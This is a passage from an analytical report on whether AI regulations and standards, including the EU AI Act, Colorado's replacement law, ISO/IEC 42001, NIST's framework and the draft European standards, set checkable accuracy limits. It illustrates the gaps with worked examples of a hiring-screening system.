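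The 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized companies, and those that have recently outgrown that category, use a simplified documentation form, according to the official text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. The Commission has to design the form, and notified bodies, the organisations that carry out third-party assessments under the Act, must accept it. If the form omits the test reports or the figures for each group, an assessor of a start-up's screening system will have to ask for them separately.

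Other amendments affect how Articles 10 and 15 apply:

- The permission to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, in order to detect bias has moved from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. It now extends to deployers, because, as the European Parliament and Council explain, their actions can cause bias too.
- A system that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.
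- For some Annex I products, the Commission may limit duties under Articles 9 to 15 where the product's own safety law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, whereas a tester would object that it is imprecise. The amendments do little to address either objection, since "appropriate", "sufficiently representative" and "acceptable" all remain.

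### Why the Act contains no limits

EU product law usually leaves technical detail to standards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that this keeps the law neutral between technologies and stops it going out of date. A minimum accuracy requirement that would have seemed demanding when Parliament and Council adopted the AI Act in June 2024 might be trivial to meet by December 2027, when the duties for Annex III systems begin.

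Bisconti and Galisai object to limits in general standards because the uses of AI systems vary so much, and legislators face the same obstacle. Annex III covers software that ranks job applicants as well as software that ranks emergency calls, where a sensible limit would allow many false alarms to avoid a single miss.

A badly chosen accuracy threshold can also be worse than no threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer app that claims 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could score about as well by always answering "no melanoma". A law that required 99% accuracy, in the statistical sense, would therefore allow a useless product.

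These are good reasons not to set one figure for all high-risk systems, but weaker reasons to set none at all, because the Act already lists high-risk uses one by one. Legislators could have set a metric and a limit for some of these uses and let the Commission update both, as it can update Annex IV. They would then have had to decide openly how many good applicants a screening system may reject, which is a question of values as much as engineering. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards bodies to avoid such questions too, which would leave providers, and eventually enforcement authorities, to answer them.

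### Can an authority assess compliance without a standard?

Under EU product law, an essential requirement should be worded precisely enough for experts to write technical specifications from it, and for providers and authorities to assess compliance if no such specifications exist. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, this approach has worked in many traditional product sectors but is harder to apply to AI. Being able to assess compliance without specifications matters in practice because the standards on accuracy and data are still unfinished.

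An authority can decide some cases under Article 15. If the instructions for the screening system omit the accuracy metrics, the provider has broken the duty to declare them. If the instructions declare 95% accuracy and a sound test under the same conditions finds 85%, the declaration is wrong. A system that performed no better than random selection could hardly be appropriately accurate under any reading.

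A correctly declared 85% is much harder to judge. Recital 74 of the Act refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, so an authority could compare the system with its competitors. If several similar products found 95% of suitable applicants in the same test, 85% would look inadequate. But the comparison requires a common test, and providers are free to choose different metrics and data. The Act addresses this only by requiring the Commission to encourage benchmarks. Article 15 is therefore precise enough to judge extreme cases and false declarations, but not an honest provider's middling result, where a limit is most needed.

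Article 10 is somewhat easier to check because it lets an assessor compare the data with the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Suppose career changers make up 20% of real applicants. A random sample of 1,000 applications would contain about 200 of them, and 95% of such samples would contain between 175 and 225. If the provider's data set of that size contains only 50, an assessor can confidently conclude, without needing a standard, that it does not mirror the applicants.

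Whether the shortfall matters is harder to judge, because "sufficiently" does not specify how large a gap the law tolerates. Matching the population is also not always desirable, since a test set may have to over-represent small groups to support a claim about each. The Act's requirement for "appropriate statistical properties" leaves room for this, but that phrase also needs interpreting.

Article 10 also allows data sets to meet the quality criteria in combination. A provider could argue that its data as a whole are representative because the training data contain many career changers, even though the test data contain none. An assessor could reply that the test data are unsuitable for the purpose, but the text does not settle the point.

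The duty to avoid errors "to the best extent possible" is hard to check for a different reason, which is that it depends on what the provider could have done. If recruiters mislabelled 3% of the applications, an assessor has to judge whether a better result was feasible. The provider might reasonably claim to have done enough if it had a second recruiter check a sample, but would have trouble defending itself otherwise. Authorities can apply this kind of test, as they do with other duties of care, but two authorities may reach different answers on the same facts.

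Article 10 nearly satisfies the rule on precision, while the central duty in Article 15 does not satisfy it for ordinary cases. Experts can write measurement methods from either article, but neither contains enough for them to derive a limit.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It regulates "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in recruitment, loan decisions, medical devices and energy supply. Article 34 requires businesses that offer such AI to have a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results as far as technically possible, and measures to protect users. They must also arrange human supervision and keep documents showing what they have done about safety and reliability.

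Most of these duties are processes, and the law names no performance metric or limit for high-impact systems. The implementing decree uses a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training to determine whether separate safety duties apply to very large systems, but this threshold does not measure how well a system performs a task. A tester in Seoul could check that the provider of the screening system has a risk plan and has assigned someone to supervise the system, but would have no more basis than a tester in Europe for passing or failing the 85%.

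### Colorado's changing law

Colorado passed a law on "high-risk" AI in 2024 and replaced it before it applied. The Colorado AI Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. In April, xAI sued to block it, and HR Dive (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge then granted a joint motion to stay enforcement. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

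The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November. The state attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, but these were still only an interim draft at a public hearing on 26 October.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and education. It no longer uses the category of high-risk AI, and it drops several of the earlier law's broadest duties, including mandatory risk management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care (Davis Polk, 2026). It also removes all references to algorithmic discrimination (CFO Dive).

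The remaining requirements are largely for documents, notices and rights. The developer of a screening system must tell employers about its intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data used to train it. An employer that uses the system in rejecting an applicant must explain the system's role within thirty days. It must also provide a way to request more information, including the system's name and version number, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

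Several elements of a checkable property are therefore present. Developers must keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years, and must notify employers of any update likely to affect the system's outputs or performance in a way relevant to its intended use. That is a clearer trigger for a new check than the EU's substantial modification, because it does not depend on whether the system still complies. But the law requires no test after the update. It contains no accuracy metric, no error limit and no method of measurement, and its numbers are deadlines and retention periods. (New York City's bias audit law, by contrast, does prescribe a metric.)

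Colorado has made its duties easier to check mainly by requiring less of the system itself. An inspector can check whether a notice was sent within thirty days, but a screening system that misses half of all good applicants can comply as long as the paperwork is right. The system's performance may still be examined, because the law leaves Colorado's anti-discrimination statutes in place and divides liability between developers and deployers according to fault. In a discrimination case, a court rather than a tester would examine how the system treated different groups, and only after someone had complained.

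### For and against open wording

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules, which supports open wording. A dispute over Colorado's draft rules illustrates their argument. The state's new law applies only if a system's output "materially influences" a decision, and the attorney general proposed a way to detect this from records. The rules would presume influence if the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the decision agreed with it.

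Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. Arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose a system and a recruiter each judge 90% of applicants correctly, make their errors independently, and never see each other's verdicts. They will both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they will agree on 82% of applicants without influencing each other. The more accurate they are, the more often they will agree. The presumption is easy to check, but it partly measures accuracy instead of influence. However, the draft lets an employer rebut it with evidence such as an independent review, so a mistaken presumption mostly leads to extra record-keeping.

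Crenshaw also wants the rules on human review to follow what the Chamber describes as the statute's simpler standard, a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. That description omits the Colorado General Assembly's requirements that the reviewer also consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not default to it. The statute gives no way to tell whether a reviewer has met the last requirement. If a reviewer upholds 98 of 100 rejections, the system may be good or the reviewer may be deferring to it.

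xAI argued in its lawsuit that Colorado's 2024 law was "unconstitutionally vague". According to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, the company complained that the law did not adequately define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination", which invited arbitrary enforcement. The legislature replaced the law while enforcement was on hold, so the complaint shows what a regulated company fears but not whether a court would accept the argument. The fear is reasonable in Europe too, where a breach of the high-risk requirements can cost a provider up to €15 million.

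Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues worry more about the people the law is meant to protect. They warn that the accuracy duty may be hard to enforce and that providers may fall back on superficial tests, which compare models with one another and take little account of the harm that particular errors cause. Their concern fits the wording of Articles 9 and 15 better than xAI's does. If a provider picks a convenient metric, sets a low threshold in advance and documents both, an authority that cannot name a better figure will struggle to object. Vague wording puts providers at greater risk when the authority is willing to act on its own reading of the law.

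The Chamber's comments show how much the preference depends on who bears the uncertainty. Crenshaw asked for less prescriptive duties, but criticises the attorney general for promising to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining the phrase, because this gives businesses "nothing concrete to plan against". A job applicant could likewise object that "appropriate level of accuracy" is undefined.

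## What management standards require of an organisation

The AI Act leaves the accuracy threshold to the provider, so much depends on how carefully the provider sets it. Management standards cover this part of a company's work. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly published the first international management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023). It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services that contain AI, so both the software company and the employer could adopt it. CEN approved it as a European standard on 13 March 2026 without changing the text, but a separate standard, EN 18286, covers the AI Act's quality management duty.

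### From scope to improvement

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024), an identical national edition, contains the full requirements, which begin with scope. The company must consider what its AI systems are for, what role it plays in relation to them, and what customers, regulators and other affected people require. It then sets the boundary of the management system, which may include only part of the company. An employer that sees a certificate should therefore check that it covers the team that builds the screening system.

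Top management must adopt an AI policy, provide resources, and make someone responsible for conformity and for reporting on performance. The policy must commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements, such as laws and contracts.

Planning is the most important stage for a tester, because the company then sets the risk criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It assesses the possible consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, estimates their likelihood where it can, and compares the results with its criteria. Repeated assessments should be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", which an auditor can check to some degree by comparing two past assessments of the same system. The company selects measures, which the standard calls controls, for each risk that needs treatment. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the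 residual risk.

A separate impact assessment covers how the system's use and foreseeable misuse could affect people. For a screening system, these people include applicants who never get an interview. The company must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment, but the company decides which outsiders may see it.

During operation, the company repeats both assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes arise. It also decides what to measure, how and when. Internal auditors check whether the company follows the standard and its own rules, and top management reviews the findings. When something does not conform, the company must correct it, look for the cause and find out whether similar faults exist elsewhere. The clause on continual improvement applies to the management system, so a company could improve its procedures every year while the screening system kept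 missing the same share of good applicants.

### One control, from its text to an audit

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine headings, from policies to relations with suppliers. Not all of them are compulsory. The company decides which controls it needs, checks them against the list for omissions, and writes a statement of applicability that names the chosen controls and justifies every inclusion and exclusion. An employer that only buys a screening tool could plausibly exclude several controls on development, but the software company probably could not.

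Control A.6.2.4 requires the company to "define and document verification and validation measures for the AI system" and to specify criteria for their use. Under the guidance in Annex B, the company should consider how it will test, whether its test data represent the intended use, and which conditions a release must meet, and its evaluation plan can include "acceptable error rates". The company does not have to justify departures from this guidance in the statement of applicability.

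An auditor who followed this control through the software company might proceed as follows:

1. read the statement of applicability to see whether the company has included the control;
2. ask for the test plan and its criteria, and compare their dates with the release date;
3. pick one release, such as 4.2, and ask for the test report;
4. compare the result with the company's criterion;
5. find out who approved the release, and what happened if the result fell short.

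A missing test report would be a nonconformity, as would a release that failed its criterion if nobody decided what to do about it. A limit of 20% on wrongful rejections would not be a nonconformity if the company had documented and approved it. When a system misses its target, the guidance allows the company to reconsider its "performance requirements". A company that measured 15% wrongful rejections against a limit of 10% could raise the limit to 20% if it recorded the decision and addressed the effect on applicants.

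### What a certificate attests

A certificate means that an outside body audited the management system and found that it met the standard within the stated scope. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) point out in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* that certification does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, add that certification audits establish whether management processes exist but not whether staff understand what they are building. The standard requires competent staff, but a company can show competence through education, training or experience, without anyone questioning the engineers about the system. The paper reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certificates covering model development as well as products. It also mentions recent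 high-profile incidents with the two companies' unreleased models. Such incidents do not in themselves contradict a certificate, since the standard requires a company to respond to failures but does not require it to prevent them all.

For its first nineteen months, ISO/IEC 42001 had no companion standard for the bodies that certify organisations against it, though they could rely on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. ISO/IEC (2025) then published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, explains that a new certification market needs specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff.

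ISO/IEC 42006 regulates conflicts of interest, auditors' technical knowledge, the use of outside experts, remote audits and the sampling of a client's sites. It also covers surveillance after certification and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. In the ISO/IEC edition, 14 of the 31 pages concern audit time, with a binding annex followed by worked examples. Rules on time make sense because a certifier could otherwise charge less than its competitors by auditing less thoroughly. The standard has no section on testing an AI system, though ISO/IEC notes that a wider certification scheme for AI products can incorporate the standard.

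According to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, an online index of compliance controls, certification runs on a three-year cycle with annual surveillance audits. A provider may replace the underlying model several times between audits. The certificate stays valid if the provider follows its own procedure for changes, so an employer cannot infer from it that anyone outside the provider has examined the current version.

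### Two firms with the same certificate

Suppose Firm A and Firm B both hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and both sell screening systems. Each tests its system on 200 qualified applicants. Firm A's system wrongly rejects four of them, or 2%, and Firm B's system rejects 30, or 15%. If these rates hold in use and each system handles 10,000 qualified applicants a year, Firm A's system will reject 200 of them and Firm B's will reject 1,500.

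| What the auditor checks | Firm A's records | Firm B's records | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk criterion | Up to 3% wrongful rejections is acceptable | Up to 20% is acceptable | Both firms have set one |
| Impact assessment | Describes the harm to rejected applicants | Describes the same harm, and notes that employers have more good applicants than vacancies | Both firms have done one |
| Test plan | 200 qualified applicants, limit of 3% | 200 qualified applicants, limit of 20% | Both firms have documented one |
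| Test result | 2% | 15% | Both systems meet their firm's limit |
| Residual risk | Management has accepted it | Management has accepted it | Both firms have the approval |
| Internal audit | Completed on schedule | Completed on schedule | Both firms conform |

Firm B's limit may suit its customers. An employer with 300 good applicants for five jobs loses little if the system discards 45 of them, while those 45 applicants lose their chance of an interview. The standard requires Firm B to consider such applicants, but it gives them no say in what the firm finds acceptable.

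An auditor could object to the 20% if it conflicted with a requirement from elsewhere. Suppose a contract with an employer allowed at most 5% wrongful rejections, and Firm B had committed to meeting that limit through its management system. The 15% would then be evidence of a nonconformity. A statutory limit would have the same effect, but the AI Act sets none. Under the standard, a limit from a law or contract can become part of a company's procedures, but the standard does not set a limit itself.

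*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) asserts that an organisation can comply with ISO standards while deploying a biased or unsafe system. The example of the two firms shows how this could happen even if everyone is honest and the auditor makes no mistakes.

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) point out in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act both presuppose that someone can break "fairness" or "accuracy" down into measurable criteria, but offer little guidance on how. Their company, Eticas, audits AI systems. They demonstrate the process for leaks of personal data, using as their metric the share of trials in which a model repeats an email address that someone entered earlier. In published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, the rate was 0% when the prompt contained no example of a leak, 51% after one example and 84% after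 three. Eticas places rates of 60% or more in its most severe band and grades a model on its worst result, so GPT-4-0314 received an E, the lowest grade.

An auditor who applied such a scale to Firm A and Firm B would get comparable results, because neither firm could choose its own bands. The auditor would then judge what is acceptable. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe their bands as a first-pass calibration and disclose them in full only for this example, so a buyer could not check most grades against a public scale.

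### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, publishes a voluntary framework that many companies could use alongside ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- *Govern* covers policies, training and responsibilities, including the responsibility of senior executives for decisions about risk.
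- *Map* establishes the system's purpose, users, setting and possible effects, along with the organisation's tolerance for risk.
- *Measure* covers the choice of metrics, testing before deployment and monitoring in use.
- *Manage* covers the decision whether to deploy, the treatment of the most important risks, and a record of those that remain.

Each function consists of outcomes that the organisation should achieve. One outcome, Measure 2.11, is that fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented". It does not specify a metric, so the maker of the screening system could compare the shares of qualified men and women that the system selects, or the shares of all male and female applicants. Either comparison would achieve the outcome, and the company could report whichever looked better.

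Measure 2.6 requires the organisation to demonstrate that the system is safe and that its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". This looks stricter, but the organisation determines that tolerance itself under Map 1.5. A NIST comparison table matches Map 1.5 with the ISO/IEC 42001 clause on risk criteria, under which Firm A chose 3% and Firm B 20%.

Some outcomes would still help an outsider. Measure 1.1 calls for a record of the risks that the organisation will not or cannot measure, which would show an employer which risks the evidence does not cover. Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system.

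NIST is revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment. The draft keeps the four functions but renames the framework the SI Risk Management Framework. SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.

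NIST is also developing more detailed guidance on testing. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August 2026 draft with a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. This could improve Firm B's test, but Firm B would still choose which assessment to use.

### The case for regulating processes

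Defenders of management standards can reply that a fixed limit covers only the failures its author thought of. Coglianese and Lazer's argument for management-based rules applies here, since a company knows far more about its own system than a regulator does. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 directs the company's attention to accessibility and to the needs of children, older people and people with impairments. Following this guidance, Firm B might discover that its system gives low scores to applicants whose CVs show a gap for medical treatment. A regulator's test of the overall rejection rate could easily miss such a small group.

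The standard also includes a control for reporting concerns about the company's role with an AI system, which few product tests would contain. According to the guidance, staff should be able to report confidentially or anonymously and be protected from reprisals. An engineer who had noticed the problem with medical gaps could report it through this process.

Process requirements also suit systems that change after sale. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI, and presented it as support for securing AI systems through continuous monitoring and updates. If security needs constant attention, a test before sale cannot establish that a system will stay secure, so someone must be responsible for monitoring it afterwards.

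These are good arguments for requiring processes, but not against requiring limits as well. Monitoring needs a threshold at which someone acts. If Firm B measures its rejection rate every month but has set the alarm at 20%, a steady 15% will never trigger it. The process still gives Firm B a figure it might not otherwise have, and an employer could demand to see that figure before buying.

### Evidence from environmental management

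Older standards offer some evidence on whether management certification changes results. ISO 14001 is the counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001 for environmental management. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, describe it as the most widely adopted voluntary environmental programme in the world. The "weak sword" of the title is ISO 14001's weak mechanism for monitoring members and punishing those that shirk.

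Potoski and Prakash analysed more than 3,000 facilities that the US Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. *Covenants with weak swords* reports that facilities with an ISO 14001 certificate reduced their emissions more than facilities without one. Well-run facilities may be more likely to seek certification and might have cut pollution anyway. But the difference remained after the researchers controlled for each facility's history of emissions and legal compliance, and tried to account for the link between its performance and its decision to seek certification.

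Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined legal compliance at nearly 3,700 facilities in a companion article in the *American Journal of Political Science*. Their study was quasi-experimental, meaning they compared groups they had not assigned at random and adjusted for differences between them. The results imply that certified facilities, as a group, complied better than they would have without certification.

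*Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* cites both of these studies and work by Arimura, Hibiki and Katayama (2008) as promising, but also cites less optimistic work by Dahlström and colleagues (2003), Ziegler and Rennings (2004), and King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005). Counting the studies on each side cannot settle the question, because they may differ in country, industry and measure of success.

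Results may be mixed partly because companies seek certificates for different purposes. Boiral (2007) observes that ISO 14001 certification improves a company's image and demonstrates commitment to customers and public authorities, and that companies often adopt the standard for this recognition. A company that mainly wants the image has reason to do the minimum that will satisfy an auditor. It can write the procedures and collect the signatures while leaving daily work much as it was. Certified US facilities have put ISO 14001 into practice in very different ways, and those differences affect their environmental performance. Firm B could likewise do the minimum for AI by copying last year's impact assessment and changing the date.

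Even the favourable results apply only partly to AI. Every facility in the two studies by Potoski and Prakash was already subject to the Clean Air Act, so certification added to binding law and government enforcement. The studies are evidence that a management standard can help firms do better under such a regime, but they do not show what it achieves without one. Recruitment software has no equivalent of an emissions limit. Repeating the research on ISO/IEC 42001 would require error rates from certified and uncertified firms, measured in the same way before and after certification.

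Knowing that certification improves results on average would also be of limited use to an employer choosing a product. If certification reduced wrongful rejections by a tenth, Firm B's rate would have been about 16.7% without it, rather than 15%. The employer would still see identical certificates from a firm whose system rejects 2% of qualified applicants and a firm whose system rejects 15%.

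## What the European standards for the AI Act specify

The European standards for the AI Act begin with a request from the European Commission, whereas no legislator ordered the international standard under which Firm A and Firm B earned their certificates. The wording of the request determines how much a tester can expect from the standards. The current request is the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025) 3871, which replaced the request of May 2023.

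### What the Commission asked for

The request covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. In each area, the drafters may write "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based" specifications, so a standard that only lists steps for the provider would satisfy this rule. The standards must also include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria", but only "where applicable", and the Commission does not explain when that is.

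| Wording of the request | Area | What the drafters have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| "objectively verifiable criteria", "where applicable" | All | A property, unless they decide that the phrase does not apply |
| "process-based" specifications | All | A process is enough |
| "a range of technical solutions and options" | All | A menu from which the provider chooses |
| "a continuous, iterative process" | Risk management | A process |
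| "ensuring an appropriate level of accuracy" | Accuracy | A property, with the level left open |
| "select, declare, and reliably measure" metrics and levels | Accuracy | A process in which the provider picks the figure |
| "suitably defined levels" for certain systems, "where justified" | Accuracy | A property with a limit, if they consider one justified |

The Commission comes closest to asking for a limit in the last row. Under it, the drafters could set a metric and a level for recruitment software, and a tester could then compare the 85% with that level. But the drafters could also decide that no such figure is justified and still meet the request. The general part of the request also mentions similar requirements for human oversight in particular uses, but the section it refers to contains none.

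In most other areas, the Commission asks the drafters to cover "all elements" of the corresponding article of the Act. A standard can meet this request without being precise. For example, a robustness standard has to cover everything in Article 15(4), which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", but the Commission does not require the drafters to turn that phrase into a number.

The request also requires each standard to show which of its clauses are necessary for which legal requirement, and to list the relevant requirements that it leaves out or covers only in part. A clause that merely refers to another standard may not be treated as covering what that standard covers. An assessor should therefore be able to see from the annex which requirements a standard covers, and a provider cannot claim that it covers more.

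### Quality management under EN 18286

Article 17 of the Act requires the provider to run a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, risk, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. EN 18286:2026, the first finished standard in the series, covers this duty. A draft appeared for public comment in October 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation of it in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October.

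CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, includes a sample of the October 2025 draft. In that draft, the provider first lists the legal requirements that apply to its AI systems and decides which systems the quality management system covers. It then writes a compliance strategy. For each essential requirement, the strategy has to rest on one or more of four things:

- a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal;
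- common specifications, which the Commission can adopt itself;
- another standard;
- another technical solution, including one that the provider develops internally.

There is not yet a cited standard for the accuracy of the screening system. Unless the Commission adopts common specifications, the software company has to find another standard or devise its own solution. The draft gives the example of a maker of AI fall detectors that relies on its own method, based on an in-depth risk assessment of the use.

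Later clauses of the draft cover design, verification and validation, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Two of the definitions would help an assessor of Firm B, which allowed its system to reject up to 20% of qualified applicants. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements, and a result of 15% meets a limit of 20%. Validation also involves asking whether those requirements "are adequate for an intended purpose". An assessor could use that definition to question the 20% limit itself, but the definition doesn't give an alternative figure.

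#### Why the EU did not use ISO/IEC 42001

The Commission allows harmonised standards to build on international standards only where those standards are compatible with the Act's purpose, definitions and obligations. In May 2024, the Commission's AI Office signalled that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act as adopted, according to adamleonsmith's Substack post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

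The main difference is that under ISO/IEC 42001 a company measures itself against its own policy and objectives, along with any other requirements it has identified, whereas in the draft of EN 18286 quality means that a product has the characteristics the law requires. Customers' expectations count towards quality in the general standard ISO 9001 but not in the draft, so Firm B could not defend its 20% by pointing out that employers are content with it.

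Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company can exclude controls if it justifies the exclusion, but adamleonsmith explains that a harmonised standard may not leave such arbitrary choices to the provider. The European text is also only for providers, so it would be of no use to an employer that merely buys the screening system.

The draft has an annex that matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, so work done for one standard still counts towards the other. BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* recommends that companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 management system use the mapping to extend it.

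Under the new standard, EN 18286, an assessor can verify that the software company has a validation procedure and followed it. Whether the system is accurate enough is left to the accuracy standard, so EN 18286 changes little for the tester with a result of 85%. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes legal requirements turned into "practical processes which can be verified", which is more accurate than the claim in its *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that the standard "changes everything".

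### What the citation changes in law

Under Article 40(1) of the Act, a high-risk AI system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15), as far as the standard covers them. It is less clear whether citing EN 18286 would create this presumption, because EN 18286 covers the quality management system required by Article 17, which is in Section 3.

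Read literally, Article 40(1) does not extend the presumption to the article on quality management systems, which EN 18286 was mainly written for. The wording also supports this reading because it gives the presumption to AI systems, and a quality management system belongs to a company. In its request, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering "the essential requirements set out in Articles 9 to 15".

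Although the wording of the Act favours the literal reading, the practice of the Commission and the standards bodies favours the wider one. The Commission ordered a standard on Article 17, reviewed it and cited it, which would achieve little if the citation had no effect on Article 17. adamleonsmith describes a presumption of conformity with that article as the purpose of the draft, but writes only that the standard will "hopefully" confer it.

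EN 18286 may still create an undisputed presumption of conformity for Article 11, on technical documentation, because that article is in Section 2. The Commission did not request a separate standard for Article 11 and told the drafters to cover it in the other standards, especially the one on quality management. How much of the article EN 18286 covers depends on what its annex lists as covered.

In practice, the dispute is about who has the burden of proof. Suppose an authority doubts that the software company's procedure for changes is good enough. If the presumption applies, the authority must show that the procedure breaches Article 17. If it doesn't apply, the company must show that the procedure complies, and following a standard that the Commission has reviewed would be strong but not conclusive evidence. A careful provider would keep enough records to show compliance in either case.

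Under either reading, Firm B gets no presumption of conformity for its error rate. Section 2 includes a requirement on accuracy, but a standard creates a presumption only for the requirements it covers, and a procedure for choosing an accuracy measure does not cover the accuracy the system achieves.

Member states and the European Parliament can object that a cited standard does not entirely satisfy the essential requirements, according to the European Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. After an objection, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission's own staff check AI standards before it cites them. It previously relied on outside consultants for such reviews.

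### Risk management under draft prEN 18228

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is more relevant to the missing limit because it covers Article 9, which requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. The public sample of the draft sent out for comment in May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), contains the table of contents, the scope and part of the definitions. According to the scope, the document requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

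The committee took this arrangement from medical devices, where the international risk management standard, ISO 14971, has an almost identical sentence in its scope. The draft also borrows terms from that standard. The arrangement is more likely to work for medical devices, because an outside body examines most devices that could do serious harm and manufacturers must support their claims with clinical evidence. The maker of a screening system has no comparable evidence on rejected applicants.

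The draft deals only with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it is not meant for managing risks to the organisation. Firm B therefore could not openly offset the harm to rejected applicants against its own savings in development costs.

#### How a provider could derive a limit

The headings of the draft give the order of the work. Clause 4.2.2 deals with management's policy for setting criteria, clause 4.4.2 with the criteria for individual residual risks, and clause 4.4.3 with the criteria for all residual risks together. Testing and risk control follow in clauses 8 and 9. With invented figures, the maker of the screening system might proceed like this:

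1. Management adopts a policy: the system, with all its safeguards, may cost at most half as many qualified applicants their chance as screening by hand did.
2. The company has experts reread a sample of old applications that recruiters screened by hand. They find that the recruiters wrongly rejected 6% of the qualified applicants. Half of that is 3%, which becomes the criterion for the residual risk.
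3. As a safeguard, a recruiter will reread every application that scores below the cut-off. The company expects this to rescue half of the qualified applicants among them.
4. The company works out how often the software itself may be wrong, and writes that figure into the test plan.

If the software wrongly rejects a share p of qualified applicants, and the second reading rescues a share c of those, the share finally lost is

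p(1 − c)

This must not exceed 3%. With c = 0.5, the test allows the software to wrongly reject up to 6%.

The criterion for overall risk guards against accepting risks that are small individually but too large together. The company could instead have treated career breaks, foreign degrees, unusual file formats, part-time work and changes of name as five separate risks, and accepted a loss of 1% of qualified applicants from each. Each risk could then pass even if the system lost almost 5% of qualified applicants in total.

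#### What an assessor could dispute

Several of these steps rest on facts that an assessor can check. The old applications may have come from a single employer with careless recruiters, in which case 6% is too generous a baseline. The second reading may also rescue fewer people than the company hopes. If recruiters who already know the low score rescue only one qualified applicant in five, the final loss is 6% × 0.8 = 4.8%, well above the criterion. An assessor could check this with a short trial, or with the logs after a few months of use.

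An assessor could also compare the limit with what competitors achieve, because both the draft and the Act refer the provider to the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission defines this as what people in the field accept as good practice, which need not include the latest research.

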